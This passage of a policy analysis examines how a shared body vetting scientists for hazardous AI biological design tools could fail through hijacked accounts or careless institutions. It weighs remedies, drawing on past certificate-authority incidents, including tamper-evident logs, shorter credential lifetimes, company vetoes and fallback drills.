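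All 20,000 credentials are then doubtful, even though perhaps only 30 are false. The five companies can and should stop accepting them that day. Each company has its own login records, which the intruder couldn't reach. If investigators can show that he was not in the system before 1 May, a company can readmit anyone who logged in before then and still uses the same personal key. That might restore access for most active scientists within a week.

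This shortcut fails if nobody can date the break-in, as happened at Microsoft. The body then has to confirm every scientist again. At half an hour each, that takes 10,000 hours, or ten weeks for a staff of 25. During an outbreak, that delay could do more harm than the false credentials.

The last case involves no attacker. Twelve of the 150 institutions have been approving their own staff without making the checks they promised, and about 1,600 credentials depend on those approvals. Nearly all the holders are real scientists, so neither the companies nor the scientists see anything wrong. A disgruntled employee might report the problem, or an auditor might find it. But an auditor who visits ten randomly chosen institutions in a given year has a 42% chance of missing all twelve, even if every visit to a careless institution exposes the problem.

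The companies can refuse new credentials from the twelve institutions that day and keep accepting existing ones for moderately hazardous tools while the body rechecks them. Suspending existing credentials for the most hazardous tools would be reasonable. If the error rate matched the 2% that Symantec found among its partners' certificates, about 30 of the 1,600 credentials would be faulty, and possibly none would belong to an impostor. The danger is that this reassures everyone and the recheck takes months.

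### Predictions that could turn out wrong

These predictions concern the first serious failure of a shared vetting body, if one happens:

| Prediction | Basis in past cases | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It starts at a vouching institution | The attack on Comodo and most of Symantec's trouble involved partners | It starts with the body's own signing key or issuing system |
| Somebody outside the body finds it | Outsiders exposed the failures at Symantec, Fina and Microsoft | The body's own checks find it first, as Comodo's did |
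| The first count of false credentials is too low | Comodo first reported seven of nine, DigiNotar revoked 332 of at least 531, and Symantec's 23 grew to more than 2,500 | An outside investigation confirms the first count |
| The last audit before the failure was clean | DigiNotar and CrossCert | The last audit identified the weakness |
| Companies act within days on a takeover and take months over careless checks | DigiNotar and Symantec | They keep accepting credentials for weeks after a proven takeover, or drop a careless body at once |

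The prediction that first counts will be too low has the best support. It also fits the Microsoft case, where the company first told the British authorities about three affected accounts and later found more. An issuer tends to count from its own records, and the failure is often a reason to distrust them.

The prediction about where the failure starts rests partly on the number of institutions. If each of the 150 institutions' accounts had only a 0.1% chance of being taken over in a year, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 14%, far above the illustrative 0.5% for the body itself. The prediction could still be wrong, because an attack on one institution might be too small to count as serious, and a skilled attacker could attack the issuing system directly.

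The Cyber Safety Review Board found that US government security requirements did not consistently demand sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens, so a cloud provider could comply and remain exposed. A shared vetting body could likewise pass its audits and remain exposed, unless its auditors test the right things.

Nobody can check any of this unless the body's failures become public, as Symantec's did. An AI company that found a false credential might prefer to tell only the body and the other four companies. The contracts would need to require publication, perhaps after a delay so that it doesn't help other attackers.

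### Logs and matching records

The easiest improvement is to keep the body's logs where an intruder in its issuing system can't change them. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, propose something similar for recording how scientists design biological sequences with AI. Each log entry would include a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry would create a mismatch with the fingerprint in the next. They consider the technology mature and see bigger obstacles in deciding who runs a shared system, the uneven burden on researchers, and finding people to review the records.

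Those obstacles would be smaller for a registry of 20,000 people, because it would produce few entries. Storage would cost almost nothing, even if the body followed the Cyber Safety Review Board's advice to cloud providers and kept records of each key for at least two years after it expires. The main drawbacks are that the body would need an independent operator and somebody to read the logs, and that it would create a second copy of sensitive data that thieves might want.

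A protected log lists every credential issued after the logging began, as long as the intruder can't switch it off, but it doesn't show which ones are false. To find those, the body has to compare its credentials with approval records that the institutions keep themselves. With the log and these records, the body might be able to narrow the 20,000 credentials that the takeover made doubtful to the 30 that no institution recognises.

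If each institution spends two hours a month on this comparison, the total is 3,600 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs. The work would burden a small institute more than a large university with a compliance office. Job changes and different spellings of a name would cause false alarms. The comparison also wouldn't detect institutions that skip checks, because their approvals would still match.

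Companies could go further and accept only credentials that appear on the body's current list, much as Google does with its own. The Review Board says this method isn't possible for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's login system. A registry of this size could avoid that problem with a frequently updated list like the one in Chew's prototype, but scientists would be locked out during an outage. The list can't replace the comparison with the institutions' records, because an intruder might control it.

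### Naming the institution

If every credential names the institution that vouched for the holder, a company can suspend one university's scientists without waiting for the body to identify them. Similar labels would have helped with Comodo's reseller, whose certificates looked like any others from Comodo. In the invented registry, naming the institution lets the companies respond to a hijacked account by suspending at most 133 people instead of all 20,000.

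Naming a scientist's institution on the credential reduces privacy, since a pseudonym offers little protection to the only virologist at a small institute. Companies might also become suspicious of credentials from unfamiliar universities, which would add to the disadvantage that scientists in poorer countries already face. The body could instead give each institution a code number and reveal the name only after an incident. This would protect the scientist a little better, and companies could still block the code at once.

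### Shorter lifetimes

A false credential that nobody notices lasts until it expires. Cutting the lifetime from a year to 90 days therefore cuts the longest possible exposure by about three quarters, but only if someone checks the scientist again at renewal, since automatic renewal would also extend false credentials.

Real checks take a lot of staff time. Ninety-day credentials would mean about 80,000 renewals a year. At ten minutes each, that is roughly 13,000 hours, compared with about 3,300 for yearly renewal. Staff who approve 80,000 renewals a year, mostly for honest people, may also stop looking closely, as CrossCert's managers apparently did when they cleared one warning after another. A PhD student in the OpenAI forum thread suggested a yearly check of identity and publications, which seems about right for most scientists. Those with access to the most hazardous tools could renew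 more often.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends replacing signing keys like the vetting body's automatically and often, for example every month. If Microsoft had done this, its stolen 2016 key would have been useless in 2023. Microsoft had stopped replacing its keys because doing so by hand was linked to an outage. A mistake in replacing keys could lock 20,000 scientists out at five companies, so the vetting body would have to test the automatic process before relying on it.

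### Vetoes and a fallback

Each company should be free to refuse a credential, or to stop trusting the body altogether, without asking the others. This protects the companies if the body is slow to admit a problem, but it can also undo much of the benefit of sharing. Suppose 1,000 of the scientists want the most hazardous tools at all five companies, and each company spends an hour reviewing each scientist. The reviews would take 5,000 hours, and each scientist would go through five of them in addition to the shared review that was meant to replace them.

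A veto can also be unfair. A company might refuse scientists who work for a competitor, or refuse without giving a reason. Requiring companies to record a reason and offer an appeal would help, but the scientist would go without access during the appeal. For moderately hazardous tools, it makes more sense for companies to accept the body's decision and veto only when they have specific evidence against a person or institution.

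A company can use its veto over the whole body quickly only if it has a replacement ready, which Dutch public bodies lacked in 2011. Each AI company could keep its own short list of scientists whose work can't wait, such as those responding to an outbreak, and verify them without using the body's records. If each of the five companies listed 200 scientists and spent two hours a year verifying each one, the total would be 2,000 hours a year. Together, the lists would cover at most 1,000 scientists, or 5% of the registry, and they would tend to favour people the companies already know.

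The companies would also have to rehearse cutting the body off. Once a year, they could stop accepting its credentials for a day and see which projects stop. Some experiments would suffer, and scientists would complain. Announcing the drill would also give everyone time to prepare, making the fallback look better than it is. But without a drill, the companies wouldn't learn which projects depend on the body until they had to cut it off.
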